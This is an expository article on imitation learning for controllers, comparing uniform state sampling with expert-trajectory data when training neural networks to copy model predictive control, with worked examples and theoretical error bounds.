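# Uniform Sampling versus Expert Trajectories: How Training States Shape an Imitation-Learned Controller

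## The controller, the expert and three sources of training states

Imitation learning builds a controller by copying an expert. The *controller*, also called a policy, is a rule that maps the *state* of a system (the numbers that describe it at one moment, such as position, angle and speed) to an action. The *expert* is a human or an algorithm that already does the task well. The *learner* is the controller in training, usually a neural network. Each training example pairs a state with the action the expert takes in it. The states can be spread evenly over the whole region of possible states, or they can come from the paths the expert follows when it runs the system. Either way, the learner comes to resemble the expert in some states, but it is harder to tell whether it will do so in the states it reaches when it runs the system itself.

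### A pendulum and its slow expert

De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, trained a network to control a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a rod swings freely from the arm's end. The controller has to swing the rod up from hanging and then balance it. The state consists of the two angles and their rates of change, and the action is the arm's angular acceleration. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler pendulum, with a torque at the pivot. Its state is an angle and an angular velocity, so every possible state can be plotted as a point in a plane.

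The expert in both cases is *model predictive control* (MPC), a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. It measures the state, uses a model of the physics to predict where candidate sequences of actions would lead over a short period, and picks the sequence that best meets its objective within all limits. It then applies the first action, discards the rest and repeats the process. De Baecke and colleagues had their MPC plan 60 steps of 30 milliseconds ahead, or 1.8 seconds, and required every plan to end exactly at the upright target.

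That expert is too slow to control the pendulum in real time. Solving the problem took 114 milliseconds on average and 733 at worst, but its plan has a new action every 30 milliseconds. The network needs about 5 milliseconds on a laptop processor. Speed is the usual reason for copying an MPC, but Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* that the copy loses the original's guarantees on limits and stability unless its designers take special steps to keep them.

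The optimisation problem does not always have a solution. In their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car whose controller plans only a short way ahead and brakes too late, so that at some point no admissible plan avoids the obstacle. The pendulum has such states too, for instance when the arm is close to its stop and moving towards it too fast to halt in time. The *feasible set* is the set of states from which the MPC problem has a solution that respects all limits, and outside it there is no expert action to copy.

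Alsmeier and colleagues write the MPC expert as a function κ(x), which takes a state x and returns an action. An engineer can therefore compute the expert's action for a state the pendulum has never been in.

### The training loss and where it looks

*Behaviour cloning* is the plainest form of imitation: ordinary regression or classification on pairs of state and expert action. Write π(x) for the learner's action in state x, and let the loss in that state be the squared gap

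ℓ(x) = ‖π(x) − κ(x)‖².

Training then adjusts the network to make one number small:

E_μ[ℓ] = the average of ℓ(x) over states x drawn from μ.

Here μ is the distribution of training states, or how often each state, or each small neighbourhood of states, appears in the data. When the data are recordings of an expert, nobody knows μ exactly. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that the average over the recorded pairs has to be used in its place. An engineer who samples uniformly knows μ because they chose it, though a finite sample only approximates it.

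The expert's rule κ does not depend on μ. If a network could reproduce κ exactly at every state, the choice of μ would not matter. Real networks have limited size and limited data, so μ determines how their errors are distributed across states. Training reduces the error more where μ is dense and less where μ is thin. Where μ is zero, training constrains the network's output only through extrapolation from other states.

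### Three distributions and a common mixture

**Uniform over a region.** *Uniform sampling* gives equal volumes of the region equal shares of the training states. A regular grid often replaces random draws. Alsmeier and colleagues solved the MPC problem at 350 evenly spaced states of their pendulum, whose state consists of two numbers. The baseline in *An Improved Data Augmentation Scheme for Model Predictive Control Policy Approximation* (2023) is a 100 × 100 grid over a pendulum's states, which would require 10,000 solutions. De Baecke and colleagues began with a grid-based data set of 15,601 points.

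Uniform sampling requires that someone can produce any state in the region and that the expert can give the correct action there. With an MPC and a model of the physics, producing the states takes no effort. With a human driver and a real car, both requirements are nearly impossible to meet, because the experimenter would have to put the car into a sideways slide at a chosen speed and then ask the driver for the correct steering angle. Gammelli and colleagues call it impractical to gather data on all the states a robot might encounter.

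Even an MPC is a less reliable expert than the notation κ(x) suggests. De Baecke and colleagues found that their solver needed a good initial guess to converge, so they kept a growing database of earlier solutions to start from. The solver could still settle on different plans for neighbouring states and give them conflicting actions. In a test from 1,000 random starting states, the expert failed to reach the target within 3.6 seconds in 4.2% of cases.

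**The expert's visitation distribution.** A *visitation distribution* describes how often each state occurs when a given controller runs the system. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, define it as the average of the state distributions at steps 1 through T, where T is the last step. In *expert-trajectory collection*, the expert runs the system while a computer records what happens, so μ is the expert's own visitation distribution.

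Training on expert trajectories has neither of the requirements of uniform sampling. Santana describes teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by joystick and the log supplies the training pairs. This doesn't require access to how the person decides, and old logs can be used even if the expert is no longer available.

Expert recordings may cover only a small part of the state space. If the pendulum always starts at rest, hanging down, with no disturbances, and the MPC always computes the same action for a given state, every swing-up passes through the same states. The data then form a curve in the four-dimensional state space, with many points clustered at the upright position, where the rod stays, and more recordings add no new states. Real experts vary more than this, but a competent one still seldom enters bad states, so its recordings contain few examples of recovering from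 them.

The **learner's own visitation distribution** is the distribution of states that occur when the learner is in control, and the learner will be judged on it. Nobody can sample from it before there is a learner, and it changes each time the network changes. Collecting expert actions for these states means running a partly trained controller and asking the expert what to do in the states it reaches, which is the idea behind the algorithm DAgger. As with uniform sampling, the expert must be available to answer queries, but nobody has to construct the states because the learner reaches them through its own mistakes.

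Much practical work combines **random starts with expert trajectories**. The experimenter draws starting states evenly from a region, runs the expert from each, and records the whole trajectory. *Constrained Deep Learning Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2021) describes a similar data set of 100,000 training points for a Furuta pendulum, taken from trajectories with random initial states and random lengths. The experimenter needs a way to start the system anywhere in the region, which is easy in simulation and laborious on hardware, but the expert then runs as usual.

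The mixture is also cheap when the expert is an MPC, because one solution contains a whole planned trajectory. In the later rounds of training by De Baecke and colleagues, up to 15 new trajectories brought 900 new data points, 60 apiece. (Strictly, the thirtieth action of a plan need not equal the action a fresh solution would give from the thirtieth state, since the fresh one looks further ahead.)

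Only the starting points in such data are uniformly distributed. A good expert steers every trajectory towards the same goal, so the later points cluster near the upright position, and states far from it appear mainly as starting points.

### Imitation error and performance in charge

*Imitation error* is the average gap between the learner's and the expert's actions on a fixed set of states, so it can be measured without running the pendulum. *Closed-loop performance* is how well the system does when the learner's actions determine the next states. De Baecke and colleagues measure it by the share of starting states from which the controller fails to bring the rod to its target within 3.6 seconds.

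A learner's average error over states only partly indicates how well it will control the system, because equally large errors count the same in the average but can have different effects. Alsmeier and colleagues view the learner as the expert plus a disturbance. In state x, the system receives κ(x) + e, where e is the learner's error, and moves on from there. De Baecke and colleagues stress that the controller may easily correct one error at the next step, while an equally large error in another state causes instability.

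Spencer and colleagues describe a case in which low imitation error is misleading. In recordings of a human driver, the previous action nearly always predicts the current one, since a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. A learner trained on these recordings can therefore score very well on held-out recordings by copying the last action. On the road, if the learner brakes once by mistake, it copies its own action and keeps braking.

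*Covariate shift* is a difference between the states in training and the states in use, while the expert's rule stays the same. It arises in behaviour cloning because the learner is trained on states the expert visited but used in states it reaches itself (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Conservatism*). This can lead to *compounding error*. For example, if the learner pushes the arm slightly too little, the rod arrives a little lower than it ever did in the recordings. The learner has no example of that state, so it makes a larger error and moves even further from the recorded states.

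A learner can face covariate shift without drifting into states where it has no data. A learner trained by uniform sampling also faces covariate shift, since no working controller visits all states equally often. But it has seen examples from every part of the sampled region, so a small mistake does not take it to states without data unless it leaves that region. Whether this coverage is enough depends on how dense the examples are.

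### Coverage as a ratio

*Coverage* means how well the training states represent the states met in use. A single inequality makes this precise:

E_d[loss] ≤ C · E_μ[loss], where C is the largest value of d(x)/μ(x).

The letter d stands for the distribution of states met in use, which for a learner in charge is its own visitation distribution. E_d[loss] is the average gap between learner and expert in those states. E_μ[loss] is the average gap in the training states, the quantity that training makes small. The ratio d(x)/μ(x) compares how common state x is in use with how common it was in training, and C is the worst such ratio over all states. (For continuous states, read d(x) and μ(x) as the shares that fall in a small cell around x.)

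The proof takes one line. Multiply and divide by μ(x) inside the average, then replace each ratio by the largest one, which is allowed because the loss is never negative:

E_d[ℓ] = Σ d(x) ℓ(x) = Σ [d(x)/μ(x)] μ(x) ℓ(x) ≤ C Σ μ(x) ℓ(x) = C · E_μ[ℓ].

Suppose the pendulum's learner spends 10% of its time in states that make up 1% of the training data, and that no other states have a worse ratio. Then C is 10, and a training loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the loss in use is at most 0.10. The loss reaches 0.10 if all the error is in those states. It is lower if the error is spread more evenly, so a large C indicates a risk of failure but does not prove it.

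When the learner reaches a state that has no training data nearby, μ(x) is zero, so the ratio is infinite and the inequality gives no bound. Spencer and colleagues say this happens in the hardest imitation problems, where the expert never visits some of the states that the learner does. Chen and colleagues prove an inequality of the same form for the error of a learned model of the environment, and add that no finite factor is guaranteed unless the ratio is bounded.

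The same ratio is standard in the theory of reinforcement learning from recorded data, where it is called the concentrability coefficient. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it is never below 1, and that a value near 1 means the data resemble the target policy's own states. The numerator in that theory is usually the visitation distribution of the best policy. If we used the same definition for imitation and treated the expert as the best policy, expert recordings would get a perfect score of 1, which would hide any mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's. When the learner is in control, d therefore has to be the learner's distribution.

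That makes C hard to control, since d is unknown until training ends. One response is to ask for data that cover every policy the training might produce. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a much stronger requirement that calls for highly exploratory data with adequate coverage of all states and actions. Uniform sampling is an attempt to meet the part of this requirement that concerns states, but it is possible only when the states can be chosen. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes coverage in recorded data as "inherited, not constructed".

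The right-hand side of the inequality is the product of C and E_μ[loss], and the choice of training states affects both, so a small C is not enough. With expert trajectories, the network has to fit only a narrow set of similar states, which tends to make E_μ[loss] small, but C may be infinite. With uniform sampling, C is finite as long as the learner stays inside the region, but it can be very large, and the network uses part of its limited capacity on states that the pendulum will never visit.

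## What proofs show about training on expert trajectories

For learners trained on expert trajectories, the coverage inequality often gives no bound. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, still proved one by assuming the worst outside the expert's states and limiting how often the learner gets there. Their bound grows with the square of the task's length. Later work proved that this growth disappears under some conditions, and that errors grow exponentially under others that are closer to the control of a pendulum.

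### From one mistake to T²ε

Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Actions are discrete, such as "left" and "right", and the expert always takes the same action in a given state, so the learner either matches the expert or makes a mistake. Let ε be the learner's mistake rate in the expert's states, averaged over the T steps. Write J(π) for the learner's expected total cost and J(κ) for the expert's. The result is

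J(π) ≤ J(κ) + T²ε.

A short proof starts with the expert in control, while the learner only computes the action it would take at each step. The learner's mistake rates over all the steps add up to Tε. The chance that it makes at least one mistake during the run is therefore at most Tε, because the chance that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their chances.

When the learner is in control, it meets the same states with the same probabilities as the expert for as long as it matches the expert's actions, so the chance that it ever leaves the expert's path is again at most Tε. The proof assumes nothing about the learner after that, so every remaining step may have a cost of 1 where the expert's would have been 0. There are at most T such steps, so the extra cost is at most Tε · T = T²ε.

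With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the chance of leaving the expert's path is at most 0.1, and the bound on the extra cost is 10, the equivalent of losing 10 of the 100 steps. In an ordinary classification problem, where a wrong answer doesn't affect the next question, the same mistake rate would give 0.1 mistakes in 100 answers.

Whether the cost reaches 10 depends on when the mistakes happen. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give an informal calculation for a learner with the same mistake rate at every step. The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1) and then loses the remaining T−t+1 steps. For the numbers above, the sum over all t is about 4.9, roughly half the bound, because a first mistake falls, on average, about halfway through the run.

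A learner that makes all its mistakes at the first step does worse. It can err there with probability 0.1 and nowhere else, and its error rate still averages 0.001 over the 100 steps. In one run out of ten it then loses all 100 steps, which gives the full average loss of 10. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) reports this cost for Ross and Bagnell's example, as (1 − εT)J(κ) + T²ε. It also cites an earlier example by Kääriäinen from sequence prediction, where the expected number of mistakes is T/2 − [1 − (1−2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2, or about 4.7 here. The formula fits a learner that stays wrong after one mistake until another happens to correct it. So when mistakes are rare, occasional lucky recoveries hardly help, and the expected number of mistakes still grows quadratically with T.

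The proof is pessimistic because it assumes the learner never recovers from a mistake. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) advises reading T as an effective horizon, or how long one mistake can propagate, rather than as the number of decisions. If the effects of each mistake in the example wore off after 5 steps, the extra cost would be around 0.5.

An expert's ability to recover is little help to a learner trained on recordings that seldom show it. DAgger queries the expert in the learner's own states, and its bound grows only linearly with T if the expert can recover quickly.

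Bagnell also describes a learner that steers a car in a video game. The learner drives off the road even though a linear predictor is adequate for the task and its error on held-out recordings is close to its training error, so it has not overfitted in the usual sense. The held-out recordings also come from the expert's states, so the error on them measures ε but does not measure what happens after a mistake.

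### From a mistake rate to a number of demonstrations

The bound takes ε as given. Rajaraman and colleagues calculated how far a set of demonstrations can reduce ε. They assumed a finite set of |S| states and N demonstrations of H steps each (H is their letter for T). Their learner memorises the expert's action for each combination of state and step in the demonstrations, and acts arbitrarily elsewhere.

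Such a learner makes mistakes only in states that no demonstration visited at that step. The proof in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* therefore bounds the probability of meeting such a state. A state that the expert visits with probability p is absent from all N demonstrations with probability (1−p)^N. Its expected contribution to the mistake rate is p(1−p)^N, which never exceeds 1/N: common states are almost sure to be in the data, and rare ones hardly matter. Adding up over all states gives a mistake rate of at most |S|/N. With this in place of ε, and with the cost limited to H in any case, the extra cost is at most of order

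min(H, |S|H²/N).

With 50 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, the second term is 50, or half the length of the run. Reducing it to 1 would take 500,000 demonstrations. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the number of demonstrations needed to keep the term the same.

Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example shows how badly a learner with mistake rate ε can perform, but behaviour cloning would not produce that learner. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning matches the expert's performance on this example after a single demonstration.

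Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid the H² without further assumptions. For every method there is a system on which its extra cost is at least of order |S|H²/N. The bound holds even if the learner can run the system itself for N episodes and query the expert in each state it reaches. In a state it has never visited, the learner does not know what the expert would do or where any action leads, so it has to guess, and the proof constructs a system in which it cannot recover from a wrong guess. DAgger's linear bound does not contradict this, because it assumes an expert that can recover.

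For a learner that knows how the system responds to actions, Rajaraman and colleagues designed a method that reduces the performance gap to the expert to order |S|H^(3/2)/N, and proved that no method can get below order |S|H/N. An engineer who copies an MPC has this knowledge, because the MPC already contains a model of the physics.

But counting states is a crude way to describe a pendulum. A grid with 100 values for each of its four numbers has 100 million states. For runs of 100 steps, the bound would be uninformative with fewer than about 10 billion demonstrations, ignoring constants. A memorising learner treats each grid cell as a separate problem, while a neural network applies what it learned in one state to neighbouring states.

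### When the horizon penalty disappears

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) allowed for learners that generalise and showed that behaviour cloning can then avoid the horizon penalty under certain conditions.

A simple case is a learner that chooses from a finite list of M candidate controllers, one of which is the expert, and discards any candidate that contradicts a recorded action. If a candidate would depart from the expert somewhere along a run with probability p, it survives N demonstrations with probability (1−p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). So with probability at least 1−δ, every surviving candidate has p at most ln(M/δ)/N. For a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.018.

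This figure does not depend on the length of the run. A longer run gives a bad candidate more chances to fail in use but also more chances to contradict the recordings, and the two effects cancel. The T²ε proof does not capture this cancellation because it measures mistakes one step at a time and then adds them up.

Foster and colleagues proved a general version for learners that output a probability for each action and train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises low probability on the action the expert took. Summed over a run, this loss measures how probable the learner makes the whole recorded sequence of actions. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, and the expert is deterministic, the learner's loss of reward is at most

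8R · ln(2M/δ)/N.

The bound becomes quadratic in H again when the conditions fail. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the bound is linear in H. If the learner also uses a separate controller for each step, with no shared parameters, ln M grows in proportion to H and the bound is quadratic. This happens in Rajaraman and colleagues' tabular setting, where the expert may act differently in the same state at different steps. A network that copies κ(x) uses one set of weights for the whole run, so it avoids this cause of quadratic growth.

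An expert that chooses at random among actions is harder to copy. Foster and colleagues proved that if rewards accrue at every step, the number of demonstrations needed to copy such an expert grows with H² in the worst case, even when all steps share parameters.

When a network is trained to copy an MPC, the condition most likely to fail is that the expert is among the candidate policies. Bagnell calls this assumption generally far too strict. A network seldom reproduces an MPC exactly, so some error remains no matter how many demonstrations it is trained on. Foster and colleagues extend their results to cases where no candidate matches the expert exactly, but their main comparisons assume that one does, and they warn that such mismatches may matter in practice.

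Their experiments agree with the theory. They used reinforcement learning to train experts for Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and for the Atari game BeamRider, then cloned the experts from datasets that varied in the number and length of runs. With total reward scaled to the same range, the gap between the clone's reward and the expert's did not grow with the horizon in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider.

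### Why continuous actions need a different proof

This theory doesn't fit Walker2d well, because Walker2d's actions are continuous. All the bounds so far are based on counting mistakes, where a mistake is any action other than the expert's. If the expert accelerates the pendulum's arm by 2.000 and the learner by 2.001, that counts as a mistake, and a network makes one in practically every state.

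Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this limitation is real for functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. From N exact samples, a learner can reduce its average error to about 1/N, but its expected mistake rate is still 1. With ε = 1, the bound T²ε exceeds the largest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing. They argue that Foster and colleagues' analysis has the same limitation, since for a deterministic expert its measure of distance is equivalent to counting mistakes. Rounding the actions to a grid would make counting mistakes useful again, but the rounding errors could then grow during the run.

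The size of the error therefore has to replace the number of mistakes, and what matters is whether the system shrinks an error or enlarges it. A system with two coordinates shows how demonstrations can leave this undetermined. The state is (x, y), the action is (u, v), and the next state is

x' = x + u, y' = 1.1y + v.

The expert plays u = −0.5x and v = −0.6y, so with the expert in control both coordinates halve at every step. If all demonstrations start with y = 0, then y and v stay at 0. The recordings determine the gain on x, which is −0.5, but any gain on y fits them perfectly because it always multiplies zero. A regression that penalises large weights will set the gain on y to zero.

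A learner with the correct gain on x and no gain on y has zero imitation error on every demonstration, including held-out ones. It also performs perfectly if it starts at y = 0 and nothing disturbs it. But if something pushes y to 0.01, the expert would reduce it to less than 0.00001 after ten steps, while under the learner it grows by 10% a step and reaches 0.01 × 1.1^50 ≈ 1.17 after 50 steps.

A linear learner can calculate the expert's gain from one noise-free sample off the line y = 0, but not from any number of demonstrations along it. At y = 1, for example, the expert plays v = −0.6, so the gain is −0.6. A noise-free sample at y = 0.001 would work just as well, but if the recording is noisy, a sample farther from the line gives a better estimate. For y to shrink, the learner's gain must be between −0.1 and −2.1, so it can underestimate the expert's correction by a little less than 0.5.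 At y = 0.01, an error of 0.005 in the recorded action is enough to reach that limit, while at y = 1 the error would have to be 0.5.

### Exponential growth in a stable system

It would be natural to blame the system in this example, since y grows whenever nobody corrects it. Simchowitz and colleagues exclude that explanation. They require the system to be stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it, in a strong sense. Take two runs with different starting states and different actions. The distance between them after t steps must be at most

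Cρ^t · (initial distance) + Σ Cρ^(t−k) · (difference between the actions at step k),

where C is a constant and ρ is below 1. With ρ = 0.9, the effect of any single disturbance has faded to about a third of C times its original size after ten steps. The dynamics are also smooth and free of noise, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner sees N demonstrations but doesn't know the dynamics and may not run the system before it has to perform.

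Under these apparently easy conditions, Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which a learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to a small amount ε_N, which shrinks as N grows. Yet for every method that returns a "simple" controller, some problem in the family makes the error in use at least

c · min(1.05^H · ε_N, 1/(ML²)).

Here c is a constant, L limits how steeply the controller's action changes with the state, and M limits how sharply that relationship curves. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The second term caps how much damage the proof can guarantee.

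The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look identical in the demonstrations. With one parameter set to 0.2, and the coordinates named as in the example above, they are:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 0.6x − 0.3y + u | 0.6x + u |
| Next y | 0.3x + 1.2y + v | 0.3x − 0.95y + v |
| Expert's u | 0.3y | 0 |
| Expert's v | −0.3x − 1.2y | −0.3x + 0.95y |

Both systems settle to zero without control input. Under its own expert, each system moves to x' = 0.6x and y' = 0. When y = 0, both experts apply u = 0 and v = −0.3x, so demonstrations that start on this line are the same in A and B.

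A learner that copies them plays v = −0.3x + ay, where a is its own guess. In system A, each step multiplies y by 1.2 + a, so y shrinks only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2. In system B, each step multiplies y by a − 0.95, so a must be between −0.05 and 1.95. No value of a works in both systems. The best compromise, a = −0.125, increases the size of y by 7.5% per step in either system, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 1.4 in 100 steps.

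System A is stable on its own because a positive y lowers x, and the lower x then pulls y back down. The expert's −0.3x term cancels that pull, and its −1.2y term stabilizes y instead. Because y is always 0 in the demonstrations, the learner reproduces the −0.3x term but has to guess how to respond to y. If it copies only the −0.3x term, the system becomes unstable.

Simchowitz and colleagues also show how the learner's own small imitation error can disturb y, without the outside push that the two-coordinate example needed. Half of the runs start in a separate region, where the expert's first action follows a curved function that a finite sample cannot determine exactly. The expert reaches zero in one step and stays there. The learner lands about ε_N away from zero in the y direction and has no data on what to do next.

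A learner that does nothing would be safe, but on the demonstrated line its action would differ from the expert's by 0.3x. The bound has a ceiling because a learner can avoid the exponential growth if its imitation error is large from the start.

The result holds for any training algorithm, including behaviour cloning, methods that infer the expert's objective from its behaviour, and reinforcement learning from recorded data, as long as the learner gets no further contact with the system. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics. With a known model, an engineer could reject every controller that fails to stabilise the system, although the search might be slow. An engineer copying an MPC usually has such a model, but one who trains by plain regression and never checks stability doesn't use that knowledge.

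In simulations on this construction, an ordinary network trained with squared loss controlled the system worse the longer it trained, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Purely random actions did better over time than all the learned controllers, because the system damps the effects of random actions.

### Which learners escape

A controller is simple in this sense if its average action varies smoothly with the state, its action depends only on the current state, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. An ordinary smooth network qualifies, with or without fixed Gaussian noise. The construction fails if the controller lacks any one of these properties. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-coordinate system, x' = ±1.1x + u (they use a general constant in place of 1.1), in which the learner does not know the sign.

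A controller with a clock can alternate between u = −1.1x and u = 1.1x. The correct one sends x to zero and the wrong one multiplies x by at most 2.2, so a disturbance of 0.01 never grows beyond 0.022. A controller with memory can do better by working out the sign from the previous step.

State-dependent randomness can replace the clock. The controller tosses a coin at each step to choose between the two actions, and the chance that x is still nonzero halves each time. But about once in a thousand runs, ten tosses in a row are wrong, and x grows from 0.01 to about 27. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, on their construction, controllers with a smooth average action and state-dependent noise still have either exponential growth or an error that shrinks more slowly with N than the imitation error does.

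A deterministic controller without memory can also succeed if it is not smooth. It divides the distances from zero into narrow bands and alternates between the two actions from band to band, so a wrong action moves the state into a band where the controller chooses correctly. The bands become infinitely narrow towards zero, and no ordinary network would learn such a pattern from regression.

Some common robot-learning methods happen to lack one of these properties. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by removing noise step by step, has state-dependent randomness. It did better than plain regression in the simulations, and improved further with action chunking, in which the controller commits to several actions at a time.

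All of these devices can fail if the system is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues construct unstable problems in which every possible controller, including random ones and ones with memory, has an error of order 2^H · ε_N, up to a constant ceiling. An imitation error of one in a million reaches the ceiling in about 20 steps. The construction needs the number of coordinates to grow with the logarithm of H, and it again assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics. An upright pendulum is also unstable, but it has few coordinates and well-known physics, so the theorem doesn't show that the imitation error there must grow this way.

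### Demonstrations that spread out

Both lower bounds rely on a direction in which the expert never strays. Theorem 5 of Simchowitz and colleagues shows what happens when it strays in all of them. They call a distribution of states *well-spread* if it meets two requirements inside some convex, bounded region:

- The density p(x) of states changes gradually. Formally, log p(x) changes by at most L per unit of distance (a different L from the one above).
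- Few states lie outside the region or within a distance σ₀ of its edge. Their total probability is at most a small number q.

Suppose that the expert's states are well-spread at every step after the first, that the expert stabilises the system, and that expert and learner are both smooth, bounded and deterministic. The system need not be stable when left alone. If the imitation error is small enough to begin with, the error in use is at most

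c · H · d · C²/(1−ρ)² · (imitation error + √q),

where d is the number of coordinates and c depends on d and on how large and how curved the two controllers' actions are. The horizon now enters as a factor of H instead of an exponent, and plain behaviour cloning is enough.

The proof works by bounding the learner's error near the expert's states. Because the density changes gradually, a state at distance σ from an expert state is as common in the data to within a factor of e^(Lσ), which is 1.65 when L = 5 and σ = 0.1. This factor plays the same role as the coverage ratio C in the earlier inequality, but for small displacements in any direction. So the learner's average error in a small ball around the expert's path is nearly as small as on the path. Because the functions are smooth, a small average error in the ball means that the learner is close to the expert everywhere in it. A learner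 that drifts a little therefore still acts almost like the expert, and the expert's stabilising effect keeps it inside the ball for the next step.

The demonstrations on the line y = 0 violate the condition as badly as possible because they have no density in the plane. Starting them at scattered values of y would help at first. But the expert halves both coordinates at every step, so after ten steps the spread of states is about a thousand times narrower and L is about a thousand times larger. The learner needs this spread, and a better expert shrinks it faster.

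Simchowitz and colleagues acknowledge this tension between a well-spread distribution and a deterministic expert. They suggest that it should be enough for the states to be well-spread when pooled across all steps, though this would introduce further factors of H. They also expect the proof to extend to states drawn from another well-spread distribution around the expert's, with each state labeled with the expert's correct action, but they leave the details to later work.

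One way to get such states is to add noise while the expert is in control. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that this is enough in continuous systems, even if the noise does not reach every direction equally.

### What a worst case leaves open

An upper bound such as T²ε holds for every system that meets its assumptions, including unrealistic ones. Proving a lower bound takes only one bad system, which can be designed for the proof. Neither bound gives the error to expect on a particular pendulum or how often real systems resemble the bad one.

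The constants in a bound can also matter more than whether it grows polynomially or exponentially. For a system with four coordinates, with C = 1, ρ = 0.9, and the limits on the size and curvature of the actions set to 1, the factor in front of the imitation error in Theorem 5 is 6.4 million at 100 steps. The exponential factor in the lower bound, 1.05^100, is about 130. If we ignore the lower bound's unspecified constant, its exponential factor overtakes Theorem 5's polynomial one only at around 350 steps. Theorem 5 explains why spread helps, but it could not certify a real controller unless the imitation error were almost zero.

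*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows by example how much the structure of a task can change the answer. It studies learners that match how often the expert visits each state-action pair, instead of copying the expert's action in each state. In earlier experiments, these learners nearly matched the expert in simulated 1,000-step walking tasks after a single demonstration, while behaviour cloning did not. The standard worst-case analysis, however, predicted that such learners would get worse with longer horizons.

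Xu and colleagues argue that the analysis was loose because it treated the errors at different steps as unrelated. For one class of tasks, in which a wrong action leads to a permanent failure state, they proved a bound on the lost reward of order min(1, √(|S|/N)), which does not depend on the horizon H. For another class, in which the state never changes, they proved that the same method's loss grows in proportion to H. The first class is more favourable, even though its failure states more closely resemble the failure in Ross and Bagnell's proof, because later steps carry information about which earlier actions were right.

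Walker2d raises a similar puzzle for behaviour cloning. Its actions are continuous, so the mistake-counting theory does not apply to an exact deterministic expert, and Simchowitz and colleagues' examples show that error can grow exponentially in such systems. But Foster and colleagues found no growth with the horizon when they cloned an expert for Walker2d. Perhaps the expert's runs varied enough to cover the directions the learner drifted in, or perhaps the robot's dynamics are more forgiving than those of the constructed examples. According to the proofs, both would help, but only measurements on the system could show which one did.

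## What proofs and calculations show about uniform sampling

Uniform sampling gives a learner data in every direction within the sampled region, including directions in which it may later drift and which expert trajectories may not cover. If the learner then closely matches the expert throughout that region, its errors remain small wherever it goes, and an engineer can extend the expert's guarantees on stability and limits to the learner. But the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and a learner too simple to match the expert everywhere may lose accuracy in the states it visits most.

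### An error bound that holds everywhere

If the gap between learner and expert is at most η in every state of the region, the average gap is also at most η under any distribution of states in the region, so the coverage ratio C no longer matters. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the next y is 1.1y + v and the expert plays v = −0.6y. Such a learner plays −0.6y + e, with an error e between −η and η, so the next y is 0.5y + e. y then settles within 2η of zero, however long the run, whereas it grew by 10% a step under the learner trained on the line y = 0.

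An MPC expert must also keep the system within limits, and a small error could push the system past one of them or out of the feasible set. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, address this by designing an MPC that tolerates errors. They first choose η, the largest error allowed in any action. Their MPC then plans against tighter limits than the real ones, and tightens them further for later steps of the plan because the effects of errors accumulate. The margins are wide enough that the next state still has a feasible plan even if every action is off by η.

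The proof treats the learner's error as the disturbance that the MPC was designed for. If the system starts in a feasible state and the learner applies the MPC's action with an error of at most η, the next state is also feasible. The same argument applies at each later step, so the real limits always hold, and the state settles in a small region around the target. The proof requires the error bound to hold in every state the learner might visit, but doesn't require knowing which of them it will visit.

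Hertneck and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor with an unstable operating point. The state is a temperature and a concentration, and the action is the coolant flow. They set η to 0.0051, about 0.25% of the action's range. By their formula, allowing even this small error makes the limits about 27% tighter at the end of the 180-step plan. An earlier robust design would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could achieve.

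They trained the network on 1.6 million feasible states from a uniform grid. Training minimises an average, so it doesn't show that the error is below η everywhere. To check this, Hertneck and colleagues drew 34,980 starting states uniformly from the feasible set, ran the learner from each, and compared its action with the MPC's in every state along the way. The error stayed within η throughout 99.87% of the runs. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share is likely to be from the true one, gives a margin of

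√(ln(2/0.01) / (2 · 34,980)) ≈ 0.0087.

With 99% confidence, the bound holds along the whole run for at least 99% of starting states. The full procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC.

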